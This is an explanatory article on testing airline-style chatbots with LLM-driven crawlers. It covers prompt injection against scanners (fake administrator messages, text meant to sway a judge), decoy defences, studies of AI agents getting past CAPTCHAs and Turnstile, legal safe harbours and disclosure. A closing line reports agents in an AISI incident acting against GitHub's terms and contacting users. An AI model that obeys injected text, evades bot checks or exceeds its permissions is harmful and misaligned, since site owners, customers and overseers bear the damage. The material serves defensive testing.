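PortSwigger considers a plain injected command such as "delete user carlos" less likely to work than a message that claims to come from an administrator or asks the scanner to verify a security finding. Scanners often run inside a company's network, so injected text may also get them to send requests to internal systems that an outsider can't reach. PortSwigger doesn't say how often these attacks succeed.

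If the airline's chatbot quotes hotel reviews, a review containing malicious injected text could reach the crawler inside an otherwise normal reply. The crawler may hold passwords for the test accounts, saved logins and a list of faults that the airline hasn't fixed yet. Injected text could also be written to influence the judge, for example by stating that the conversation meets all the criteria.

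PortSwigger recommends assuming that an attacker can take control of the model and limiting what the scanner could then do. The scanner should have its own test account, separate from any administrator's, with only the permissions it needs for the current test. The website's server should enforce the access rules, because the model can't be relied on to follow them. Any text that users can change, such as a comment or a profile field, should count as untrusted.

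ZAP, an open-source website scanner, also separates the model from the tools. Its language-model add-on gives tools only to trusted model providers, and users can turn the tools off for a particular chat. It puts markers around text from the tested website and shows every tool call as it happens. ZAP's developers warn that such markers reduce but don't eliminate the risk of prompt injection. By default, the add-on trusts models that run on the user's own computer. This makes sense for privacy, but local models are also vulnerable to prompt injection from a malicious page.

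A chat crawler doesn't need most tools. The part of AgentEval that plays the customer returns only the next message or a decision to stop, so injected text can ruin a session but can't make the crawler open another page. The effect could still spread to later sessions, because AgentEval's planner reads the earlier traces. Injected text could do much more harm through a browser agent with saved logins, which is another reason to use the agent only to find the chat window's controls and leave the typing to a script.

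### Decoys for LLM-based scanners

A website's owner can also mislead a crawler on purpose. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) presents a defence that leads LLM-based scanners away from a site's real pages. It adds links, forms and snippets of code that imitate the site's own but are invisible or barely visible to people, such as a link one pixel wide. These lead to generated pages that look like the rest of the site. The decoys have their own database, so a scanner can use some of the forms to create an account and find it again later.

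Zeng and colleagues tested three scanners on 12 web applications, with two language models and three repetitions, for 216 runs. On average, 93.0% of the distinct pages that a scanner requested were decoys. In another set of runs, the researchers told the scanners about the decoys and instructed them to explore only genuine pages. The share of decoys still ranged from 85.6% to 94.8%, depending on the scanner and model.

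These percentages partly reflect how many decoys there were. WebMaze generated 8 to 405 decoy pages per application, and a scanner that opened every page would visit all of them. Two of the scanners also guess addresses from a list, so they could find decoys without following a trap. The share of pages with known flaws that the scanners reached is clearer evidence. On the practice site DVWA, all three scanners reached every such page without WebMaze and none with it. On the OWASP Benchmark, another test application, YuraScanner's share fell from 73.9% to 1.0%.

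The study didn't include any chat crawlers. A crawler that stays inside the chat window would avoid these decoy links, but a browser agent looking for the chatbot could follow one to a fake support page and waste its budget there. It might also report faults in forms that customers never see. A tester with the owner's permission can ask for a list of the real pages or have the decoys switched off.

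### Can the website recognise the crawler?

Two studies tried to identify AI agents from the traces they leave while browsing. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used test websites that the researchers visited by hand and also sent six AI agents and several scripted tools to visit. They looked at each visitor's internet address, how it set up an encrypted connection, and browser details such as screen size. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared the browser details, typing, scrolling and mouse movements of seven agents with those of 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website.

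In each study, a program was trained to identify each visitor as a human or a specific tool. The table gives each program's F1 score, which combines the share of visits of each kind that it finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 0.54 | Not tested |
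| Encrypted connection | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Browser details | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | Not tested | 0.999 |
| Everything the study used | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The agents could be identified by how they used the mouse and keyboard. Their pointers jumped straight to each button. Some agents pasted their text, and the rest typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

Both programs would probably score lower on live websites. In both studies, the program only had to recognise tools it had been trained on. All the human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from two of the team's own computers. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested their program on a task it hadn't seen in training, its score based on behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, though it was still at least 0.93 with browser details included. A chat window would also be a new task for that program.

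Even a service that can recognise an agent may fail to stop it. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. The scripted browser tools Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer failed two of the checks, a CAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile. In the other study, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

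Bot checks on a live service could distort a comparison between scripted and LLM-driven crawlers. If a CAPTCHA stops the scripted crawler but not the LLM-driven one, the LLM-driven crawler will find more faults even if its messages are no better. The tester should therefore count blocked sessions separately.

A website could also let the crawler in but treat it differently, for example by giving suspected bots a cheaper model or stock answers. The crawler would then produce a complete set of traces, but testers would learn little from them about what customers see. Neither study examined whether chatbots do this. A tester can check by having a person repeat some of the conversations in an ordinary browser, several times each because replies vary anyway.

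Disguising the crawler may not help it avoid bot detection. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect, because the altered browser details contradicted each other. A tester with the owner's permission doesn't need a disguise, because the owner can exempt the test accounts from bot detection. The owner can still leave the chatbot's own filters on, since they are part of what is being tested.

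### How long a careful crawl takes

AgentEval's usual exploration takes at most 72 turns. If the tester then runs 50 tests of up to ten turns each, the crawler may send

72 + 50 × 10 = 572 messages.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues used a cap of 150 messages every three hours for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At that rate, an evenly paced crawl of 572 messages takes about 11.4 hours. Sending each batch of 150 as fast as possible, at 22 seconds per message, shortens the crawl to about 9 hours and 45 minutes but puts more load on the service at once. Running every test five times brings the total to 2,572 messages and more than 51 hours.

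Other services may allow more or fewer messages, so the tester should ask the owner for a suitable limit. A slow pace is also safer, because at 50 messages an hour a person can follow the conversations and stop the crawler before it repeats a harmful action many times. However, a slow crawl can last several days and the chatbot may change during that time, so every trace needs a date and time.

### Permission to test

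The airline can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but the chatbot may run on another company's software and use a third company's model. The airline can't waive those companies' terms of service. An outside tester also needs the airline's permission.

Terms of service have long discouraged this kind of research. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, based on a review of seven leading AI developers, reports that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. According to the brief, AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending the accounts of people who report flaws. If a crawler's account is suspended partway through a run, anything it had set up in that account is lost.

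Unauthorised testing can fall under computer-misuse laws, which are separate from a website's terms. In the United States, the main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under this law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind other countries. It was also unclear how well such protections covered research on AI behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw.

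In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to clarify this. As Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains, a company that adopts it commits to:

- treating good-faith AI research as authorised
- not taking legal action against the researchers
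- granting limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service
- supporting researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research

The terms cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the airline adopted them, they wouldn't automatically protect a tester from the airline's model supplier.

Good faith depends on how the tester behaves. IBM (2025) requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming individuals, the public or IBM. A crawler that risked cancelling strangers' bookings would be hard to defend under that rule. HackerOne doesn't count research done for extortion as good faith, and it advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. Before a chat crawler's first session, the tester could send the airline a list of the planned attacks, the accounts and the message limit.

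### Reporting what the crawler finds

A tester who finds an exploitable fault should tell the owner privately and give them time to fix it before publishing. If the fault exposed a customer's data, the tester should stop, keep only enough evidence to show what happened, and not try to find out how many other customers are affected.

A report may have to go to several companies. GitHub says it will give a third party a researcher's name or contact details only with the researcher's written permission. It shares even anonymous details of a report only after the third party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher.

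There is little systematic evidence on how companies respond to reports about chatbots, beyond the mixed replies Kaya and colleagues got from plugin makers. After its own incident, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI and GitHub then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the GitHub users the agents had contacted.
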